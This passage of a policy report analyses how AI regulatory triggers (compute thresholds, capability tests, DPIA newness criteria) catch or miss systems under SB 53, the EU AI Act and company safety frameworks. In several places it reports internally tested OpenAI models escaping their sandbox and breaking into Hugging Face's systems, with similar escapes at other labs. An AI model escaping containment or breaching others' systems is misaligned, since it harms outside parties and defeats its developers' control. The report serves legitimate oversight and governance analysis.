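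METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

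Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company's best estimate was below two, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about. A company trying to hide the result would probably not have given METR the private report or let METR publish its disagreement, so the episode is better evidence of favourable wording than of deceit. The public learned of it only because an outsider had seen both versions.

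METR was an outside evaluator, but it still depended on Anthropic. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR ran only a few tests of its own. According to Brinsa, METR controlled its methods and conclusions in the longer assessment that autumn, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decided what evidence METR could publish. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

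METR does these reviews under an unpaid agreement, which removes one common source of bias, but it needs the company's permission to do another. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its reviewers acknowledged that their methods at the time would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

### Auditors, fines and whistleblowers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance that would make the limits of an audit explicit. The first matches the best current practice and leaves the auditor heavily dependent on what the company provides. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more private information and has them examine the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level,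 and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. They also want rules to stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months, as Kaplan has proposed, would be harder to mislead than visitors with ten days of access. They could watch staff run the tests and ask why a promising technique had been left out. But they could become too friendly with the people they assess, so the waiting periods would matter for them too.

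Audits are also limited as a remedy for avoidance. Illinois will require them from 2028, but only for large developers whose models have passed the compute threshold. An auditor can tell whether such a developer follows its framework, but a company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold will never hire an auditor.

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information. It can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, using independent experts if it wishes. These powers make it risky to report a false compute figure, since an invoice may later contradict it, but they are less useful against weak elicitation. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were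 reasonable and made in good faith, and a company that reported its 20% score accurately could probably rely on that exemption.

Employees may be the most likely to notice weak tests, because they know which experiments the company decided not to run. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but only those whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only ran the training cluster could expose a false compute total, but might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to anyone who reports a breach in a work-related context. Whistleblowers are most useful where someone has broken a clear rule. A tester who thinks the team should have allowed ten attempts instead of one has only a professional disagreement to report, unless the law or the company's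 framework specifies how thorough the tests must be.

### How much avoidance there is

A novelty trigger is the easiest to avoid, and its avoidance is probably the hardest to detect. A compute trigger is the hardest to avoid, and a capability trigger falls between the two.

| Trigger | Cost of avoiding it | Chance of detection | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | Almost none | Low, unless someone complains or the product is famous | Interviews and individual cases, but no rate |
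| Compute | A weaker model, dearer answers or difficult engineering, unless the cheaper method pays for itself | Moderate for runs on rented chips, lower in private data centres | Possible techniques, but no confirmed case |
| Capability | Low, since fewer tests cost less, though the company may misjudge its own model | Moderate after release, when outsiders can retest; low for internal models | Weak tests and disputed judgements, but no proof of intent |

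Concern that developers will evade compute thresholds exceeds the evidence that they do. Pistillo and Villalobos describe "potential" loopholes, and Hyperdimensional expressed little worry about leading companies hiding their training runs. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. That may not be avoidance, since better methods also save a company money and chips. Anthropic volunteered the information, and it publishes safety frameworks and test results whether or not a particular model passes the threshold.

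If developers were limiting training compute to stay below a threshold, their models should cluster just under it. In 2016, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found this pattern in France, where several labour duties begin at 50 employees and unusually many firms have 49. A regulator could look for similar clusters below 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations if developers published how much compute they used. A cluster would be weak evidence unless the regulator had figures for many models near each threshold.

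Privacy regulators could get an answer sooner by asking a random sample of organisations that use AI for the records of every screening that ended in "no DPIA needed", then repeating those screenings themselves.

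## Which systems are caught needlessly and which are missed

A trigger can miss a dangerous system even when nobody is trying to evade it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

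### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face incident

In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) dates the break-in to late July but adds that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

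The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The threshold is probably the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". The National Law Review lists four kinds of event in that definition, and the statute attaches conditions to each.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the break-in fit? |
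|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a death or injury results | No. The models attacked another company's systems, with no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The law reserves this term for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or injury results | Only in part. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
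| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable. It depends on whether the escape involved deception and on what the test was for |

Under this definition, losing control of a model counts only if someone gets hurt or the model also deceived its developer. This fits poorly with the law's purpose. According to the findings reproduced by AGORA, the legislature wanted reports so that the government could respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and a loss of control that injures nobody is useful evidence that they have emerged.

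The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. Each kind of incident must involve a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not said whether either of the two models meets that definition. The state's explanation is enough to account for the result on its own. But a wider definition of incidents would still not cover an escape by a model below the threshold, such as most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

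OpenAI described the gap differently when it asked California to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request to the incident. SB 53 already covers developers during training, under the definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and large developers must report on the risks of internal use. The law therefore probably covered OpenAI, but none of its duties fitted what had happened.

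Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. A California Assembly committee analysis had called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that was much narrower than SB 1047. The earlier bill had the same compute threshold, but its definition of an incident required no injury. A model acting without a user's request could qualify if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 1047 would therefore have been more likely to require a report, which suggests that the definition of an incident was the main problem.

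California's review of its AI safety laws, published on 18 November, also identifies reporting as a weakness. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. The review recommends much stronger state powers, including wider incident reporting, but none of its headline recommendations would change the compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues published eight days before the review, likewise concludes that California must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. It lists which companies to cover as a separate question.

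European law might not have required a report either. The AI Act's lower threshold makes it more likely to cover the models, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the reporting duty has important limits. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, which could exclude a model in an internal test. A serious incident must also lead to a result such as serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Institute wants regulators to interpret the Act in light of its purpose so that such incidents do not go unreported. It cites two other incidents that came to light later, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and a breach of an Australian government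 health portal in June.

### 10^25 or 10^26

How high to set the compute threshold became a separate dispute in Washington that autumn. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic defines frontier models using the European figure of 10^25 operations. It also has a size condition because it is aimed at large developers.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the bill in October. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but thought that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that rich companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance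 more easily than small ones, so the rule could strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. He also put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure four days later that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sacks could still be right about the very largest models, but a threshold near 10^27 would miss even more frontier models than the state laws do.

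Sacks's argument is stronger for models that have fallen behind the frontier. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. At the sixfold yearly rate of improvement in training efficiency, a developer could match it two years later with about 10^24 operations. A threshold of 10^25 covers the old model but could miss a new one that is just as capable. If the aim is to watch the frontier, imposing duties on the old model achieves little.

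A start-up can also reach the threshold with the money from one good round of investment, since Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^25 operations at $7 million. At that price, the $4 million that Magic spent on its larger model would buy about 6 × 10^24 operations, so a similar company would cross the threshold with a run less than twice as large.

Most AI start-ups never train a large model from scratch, but pay to use another company's model or fine-tune one that anyone can download. "Most of Silicon Valley" is therefore a large exaggeration for the near future. Even Kumar and Manning's highest forecast, 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, would mean far fewer than 306 developers, because the big companies each release several models.

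A badly worded bill could catch start-ups that only fine-tune existing models. Suppose a start-up spends 10^22 operations adapting Meta's Llama model. If the law adds Meta's compute to the start-up's, the total is above 10^25, and under a threshold at that level the start-up has a frontier model. California's definition of a frontier developer prevents this by requiring that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. This wording has mattered little so far because very few downloadable models are above California's threshold of 10^26. It would matter much more in a federal law with a threshold of 10^25.

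The size condition is the main reason small companies are spared. The table applies California's revenue figure of $500 million to invented developers to show how such a condition changes the result.

| Developer and model | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 and over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company, 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Leading AI company, 8 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
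| Start-up with $30 million in revenue, 2 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Large bank with its own general-purpose model, 1.5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small start-up that spends 10^22 operations adapting a model of 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Depends on whose compute counts | Not covered |

With the size condition, the lower threshold adds the second company's model, which California misses, and leaves out both start-ups. It also adds the bank, whose model probably endangers no one outside the bank. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed different size limits for a federal transparency law, which would cover only developers with around $100 million in yearly revenue or around $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. A successful AI start-up can now reach $100 million in revenue within a year or two, so Sacks's word "eventually"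 would be partly justified at that level.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same trade-off between covering too many systems and covering too few. Applying the rules only to companies above a certain size eases this trade-off but exempts small companies with dangerous models.

### A trial with 153 novices

Capability triggers should make fewer mistakes of this kind, since they depend on what a model can do. But in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. A later experiment gives some idea of whether these precautions were necessary.

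Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble part of the process of producing a virus. The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether AI would help more people complete the core set of tasks.

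Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

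The trial suggests that the 2025 safeguards may have covered systems that didn't need them, at least as protection against novices working in a lab. But so few people in either group finished that the result is inconclusive. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would nearly double the success rate, which would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

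The result also depends on what testers measure. In Anthropic's trial before it released Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. A good plan is easier to produce than a successful experiment, since a novice who knows each step may still contaminate the cells. Anthropic had the planning result when it decided to use the safeguards, and the laboratory result appeared nine months later. The decision was reasonable on the evidence available, even if the safeguards turn out to have prevented little.

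These findings are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5. People have also had another year to learn how to get useful answers from AI. Laboratory work is still physically difficult, so a new trial might again find a smaller effect than written tests would predict, but someone would have to run it to find out. If a trial takes a summer in the laboratory and six months of analysis, few people will usually still be using the models it tested when the results come out.

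The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face are an example of the opposite error. Below the Critical level, the company's framework required safeguards only before release, which assumes that a model does its damage after release. These models caused harm while OpenAI was still testing them, and Constantin reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules as a result. Even a test that measures a model's capabilities correctly can come too late to prevent this kind of harm.

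### Facial recognition in Cardiff and debt letters in Australia

One of the best-documented cases for newness as a trigger involves a system that the law caught correctly. In 2017 South Wales Police began using live facial recognition to compare the faces of people passing its cameras with those on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street that December and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. The force had written a DPIA, which British law requires for high-risk police processing under a provision much like Article 35. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the assessment did not comply with the law.

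The force had considered privacy in its DPIA, but had assumed that its use of the cameras was lawful. The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Because the force had overlooked this, its DPIA did not properly assess the risks to people's rights or the measures needed to address them. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. It did not accept Bridges's argument that the use of the cameras was disproportionate.

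This case would count as a success in a tally of over-inclusion and under-inclusion, since the force assessed a risky new system before the case reached court. But the DPIA missed the main legal problem, and so did the High Court when it accepted the DPIA in 2019. The Information Commissioner later cited that judgment when he closed the Snap case. If a DPIA can fail in this way even when the system is controversial and the force expects scrutiny, regulators should not assume that a wider trigger will give people much more protection.

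Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with virtually no new technology. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to find supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income, and send her a debt notice unless she could prove otherwise.

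In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement after finding that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. A clerk could have done the calculations by hand, and the agency had long compared its records with those of the tax office. It increased the scale of this matching by removing most of the checks that staff had made before sending a notice.

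One could fairly call the scheme a novel application of an existing technology, which the ICO's list allows, but an official who saw the change as an efficiency measure would have had little reason to think of it that way. The scheme would have met the full European test even without counting as new, because it met at least three other criteria: it combined datasets, made automated decisions with serious financial effects, and targeted people who often had little money. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes public benefits, so it would also cover a system like this directly.

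A newness trigger can also catch very small projects needlessly. Requiring a second criterion exempts the small bookshop that corrects delivery addresses, but not a care home that uses a language model to correct the spelling in its residents' birthday cards, because the residents are vulnerable. The British list would also require a DPIA for the care home.

### Which error is worse

Whether it is worse to catch too many systems or too few depends on the cost of the duty and the size of the harm. Let c be the cost of complying, p the chance that the system will cause a serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and r the share of the risk that the duty removes. It is worth covering the system if

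p × r × H > c

Suppose a harm would cost $1 billion and a regulatory duty would reduce the risk of it by a tenth. If the duty is an audit that costs $1 million, it is worthwhile only for models with more than a 1% chance of causing the harm. If it is a notice that costs $10,000, it is worthwhile above a 0.01% chance. A legislature that uses the same threshold for both duties will almost certainly set it wrong for one of them.

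Much of the disagreement arises because people have different duties in mind. Privacy regulators are thinking of a duty to write a document, so they worry more about missing a risky project than about catching a harmless one. Sacks is thinking of compliance costs that a small company must pay before it has many customers, and of the competition lost if the company gives up. Amodei, who has called for federal legislation, includes biological attacks and loss of human control among the dangers. Even a very small probability of losses on that scale justifies an expensive duty.

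Supporters of compute thresholds disagree about which error is worse. Heim and Koessler, who want the threshold to act as a filter, consider missing a model the more serious mistake, while the Transformer essay and California's legislature put more weight on sparing small developers. Both groups can support a threshold of 10^26, but only Heim and Koessler have a strong reason to lower it as methods improve.

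AI companies mostly treat missing a dangerous capability as worse than restricting a system needlessly, and their precautions in 2025 are consistent with that. They also learn about the drawbacks of caution sooner than a legislature would, because blocked customers complain. Nobody complains about a danger that tests missed until it causes harm, so commercial pressure mostly pushes companies to correct needless restrictions first.

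| Trigger | Caught needlessly | Missed | Error its supporters think worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | A care home's spelling correction for birthday cards | Robodebt, if newness were the only test | Missing a system, because an extra assessment is cheap and the harm may be unknown |
| Compute | The largest Llama 3.1, at a threshold of 10^25 | The frontier Claude models below 10^26, under SB 53 | Missing a model, for those who want a filter; burdening small developers, for those who want a high threshold |
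| Capability | Possibly the models that companies restricted as a precaution in 2025 | The OpenAI models that escaped during testing | Missing a capability, because the harm could be catastrophic and a company can relax its safeguards later |

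## Who may change a trigger, and how quickly

Only someone with the power to change the trigger can correct errors like these. If officials can change a threshold by regulation, they can keep it current as methods improve and budgets grow, but companies and politicians will press them to change it in their favor. A threshold that only a legislature can change lets developers know for years which rules apply, but it goes out of date in the meantime.

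The American figure of 10^26 has had both problems. President Biden's executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models had to report and to update the definition regularly, with 10^26 as a stopgap until the Secretary did so. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the figure, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The figure outlasted the order because three state legislatures copied it into statutes, where it is much harder to change.

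Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies disclose what they know, which can better inform later laws. This depends on legislators passing those laws while the evidence is still current.

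### The European Commission's two powers

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts after consulting national experts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, cannot rewrite a delegated act, but either can block it within three months, or six if it asks for more time. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

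The Commission's second power is to designate a model as belonging to the systemic-risk class. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which range from benchmark results to the number of users. Parliament and the Council have no part in the decision, so designation should be much quicker than changing the figure. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But each designation covers only one model and gives other developers little idea of whether theirs will be designated.

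The figure was still 10^25 in December 2026, so the Commission has not used its first power. It does not appear to have used the second either. It could not fine providers of these models until August 2026, and may have seen little point in changing a rule it had barely begun to enforce.

In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues compared three ways to keep the figure current:

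- **A link to the largest training runs.** The threshold adjusts itself, but developers find it hard to plan, and a leading company could time its disclosures to move the line. It also takes no account of better methods.
- **Reviews at fixed intervals.** Industry and outside experts have time to contribute. Developers can schedule their models around a known date, though, and the technology may change between reviews.
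- **Continuous assessment by an expert body.** Permanent staff build up knowledge and can respond to a breakthrough. This costs more, and a developer may find that the rules have changed partway through a project.

They leaned towards the third, combined with reviews twice a year. To reduce surprises, they suggested that the regulator publish a projected range for future thresholds, since a training run typically takes two to six months. They would also allow emergency changes after a breakthrough.

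Twice-yearly reviews are hard to carry out through delegated acts, because the objection period alone can last three to six months. The Commission might have to start one review before the result of the last had taken effect. The Act has no faster procedure for emergencies, so designation is the only quick response.

The reviewers would also have had poor forecasts. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A review based on that range could have justified almost any threshold. Erben and colleagues suggested raising the threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk in the models it covers, and lowering it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would bring in many older models.

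### What California's legislature kept for itself

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislative session ended, lists the removal of this power among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". A yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology replaced this power.

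The other changes narrowed the law too. Before it was enacted, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. A committee had added the $100 million test to spare small start-ups, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis. Setting a threshold by statute doesn't remove the pressure to change it, but most of that pressure comes before the vote.

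Legislators also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which helps explain why the law did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in.

California's review process is slow. The department's first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, and ordinary California statutes take effect on the following 1 January, so the threshold would probably not change before 2028. A two-thirds vote in both houses could make a change take effect immediately. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 came into force will take about 2.8 × 10^24 by January 2028.

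### California after the break-in

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's proposal that the framework "be amended to expand safeguards". Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that a model could not get round the company's own controls.

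The request would change when the duties begin but not the compute threshold. OpenAI also defined the incidents narrowly, in terms that closely match what its own models had just done. Because the definition requires a threat to confidential information, an escaped model that only shut down a company's servers might fall outside the amended law. OpenAI knows more than most legislators about how such escapes happen, so its advice is useful, but it also has an interest in what the definition covers.

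The legislature had almost no time to act on the request, because its session ended ten days later. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September, and on 18 November the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The agency consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

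Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework and the state checks whether the developer follows it. According to the Governor of California's summary, the report would instead have the state set baseline standards and independent testers examine models throughout training, development and deployment.

The summary applies the baseline to "all AI companies" but does not define the phrase. Taken literally, it would remove the compute threshold for the baseline duties and cover a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model. Legislators will probably want a threshold somewhere, because independent testing at every stage would be far too expensive for most small firms.

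Two other recommendations would give the state powers that depend on an official's judgement of danger. The state could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its successors. Officials could use these powers against a danger nobody anticipated. The powers are also the hardest for a developer to plan around and the most exposed to political pressure, since an official may have to decide within hours whether to shut down a product that millions of people use.

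Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. Two bills appeared in December, before he took office. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

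The other bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta supports, would limit the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to self-improving AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it targets the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The caps are a much heavier restriction than the definition that Bonta's own office lost the power to adjust in 2025, fifteen months before he made this proposal.

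### Lists for impact assessments

The wording of the GDPR's newness trigger has not changed since 2016, but national regulators can change how it works through their lists of processing that requires a DPIA. If a draft list affects people in several EU countries, the regulator sends it to the European Data Protection Board. The Board normally has eight weeks to give its opinion, with six more for complex cases. If the regulator rejects the opinion, another regulator or the Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision.

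This procedure applies when a regulator adopts or changes a list. The GDPR sets no date for reviewing a list, so a technology can stay on it until a regulator decides to remove it. Because the UK has left the EU, the ICO can now revise its list without the Board's opinion.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the national lists with two common ones, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. One would list processing that requires a DPIA, and the other processing that doesn't. The proposal also includes a common template and method for DPIAs. The Board would draft all of these, and the Commission could change them before adopting them. They would be reviewed at least every three years.

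A company that sells the same software in ten countries would benefit, because it could screen the product against one list. The fixed review is also better than none, but three years is a long time for a list that names technologies, given that the share of EU businesses using AI more than doubled in two years. The proposal would also give the final decision to the Commission, which has the job of promoting European industry, instead of to independent privacy regulators.

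The proposal was still before Parliament and the Council in March 2026, when the Board put its own template out for consultation. Until Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, the national lists remain in force. The Board's template doesn't need a new law, but it leaves the differences between those lists in place.

### Company thresholds as models came closer

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Any of them can rewrite its capability thresholds faster than a legislature can change a law. This speed is useful when a threshold turns out to be badly designed, but it is also worrying, because a company has the strongest reason to revise a threshold when its next product is about to cross it.

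Anthropic's policy is the oldest and has changed several times since September 2023. At first, a model that showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help would have required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to further study, reasoning that the ability alone did not justify the safeguards. The French research group SaferAI called the revised policy a step backwards, mainly because it relied more on descriptions and less on measurable levels.

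The next disputed change was to the duty attached to a threshold. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer had to prevent theft of a model's weights by employees who already had access to systems handling them. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirement just before having to meet it.

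In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI research. The old threshold was whether a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, which Anthropic was finding hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. The new one is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In the same revision Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine he worried that danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

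Critics can point out that each of these changes loosened a requirement, and that the last two came when a model was close to triggering it. Anthropic replies that it wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them, and that their flaws become clear only when a model gets near. The dates fit both accounts, but Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that they were needed, which a company trying to avoid its own rules would be unlikely to do. The new research threshold has also given it little margin, since by November it was telling investors that it might soon meet that one too.

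Google has moved mostly in the other direction. It has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and the latest, from April 2026, added the tracked levels below its critical ones. By then, some of its models had come close to the critical levels. In August 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning threshold for chemical and biological weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they mean Google starts reducing a risk before it becomes severe. It also approves of the higher security standard for misuse.

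The post is more critical of how Google will apply the new levels. Google doesn't explain how the "significant" harm in its tracked level for biological weapons differs from the "severe" harm in its critical level. Google could therefore move a model between the two levels by reinterpreting a word, without publishing an amendment. The framework also doesn't make clear who can block a release, and it provides for outside experts only "as needed".

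Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right in its framework to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

SB 53 makes large developers publish and justify material changes to their policies, which exposes a convenient revision but doesn't prevent it. A stronger rule would let a company apply a looser requirement only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to hold Opus 4 to the older security standard but could still have corrected its policy for later models.

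### Formulas, expiry dates and automatic reviews

A legislature can also write a formula into the law so that the threshold changes without an amendment. The table shows where four rules would have put the European threshold from August 2024, when the AI Act came into force.

| Rule | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed figure | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Rises fourfold a year, with training budgets | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
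| Falls sixfold a year, with better methods | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| A tenth of the largest known training run | 5 × 10^24 | More than 10^25 | Perhaps 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 |

After two years, the rising and falling thresholds differ by a factor of almost 600. With a formula, the legislature doesn't have to amend the law each year, but it has to decide at the start whether the threshold should follow the leading developers or a given level of capability.

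The last row uses figures from Kumar and Manning, who put the largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations. No known run in 2024 was larger. By April 2025 two public models had passed 10^26, which would have lifted the threshold above 10^25. The range for 2026 is rougher because it rests on one outsider's guess of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5 and on David Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models.

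A relative threshold would give the regulator a fairly steady workload, although Kumar and Manning's 90% range ran from 6 to 35 new models a year. But one company's very large training run raises the threshold for everyone else. By some estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took more than 4 × 10^26 operations to train. If so, it would have raised the threshold enough that month to end the duties attached to the largest Llama 3.1 model.

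The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that public estimates for Claude models had been too high. If estimates for the largest runs were also too high, a threshold based on them would have been too high and could have missed some of the strongest models of 2026. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by collecting the figures confidentially and announcing one threshold each January for the whole year.

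An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the figure, but it is a crude way to do so. If the 10^25 presumption had expired two years after the AI Act came into force, it would have ended on 1 August 2026, one day before the Commission could start fining providers. Parliament and the Council might have renewed it in time, but they spent part of that year postponing other duties in the Act, and a deadlock would have left the EU with no compute threshold. A safer rule would lower the figure if nobody renewed it, giving companies a reason to want a decision. In California, a two-year expiry would have changed nothing yet, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

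A third option is an automatic review after a serious incident. In 2024 and 2025 this would probably have done little. The release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 was a good reason to reconsider compute thresholds, but nobody was hurt, so no review would have started.

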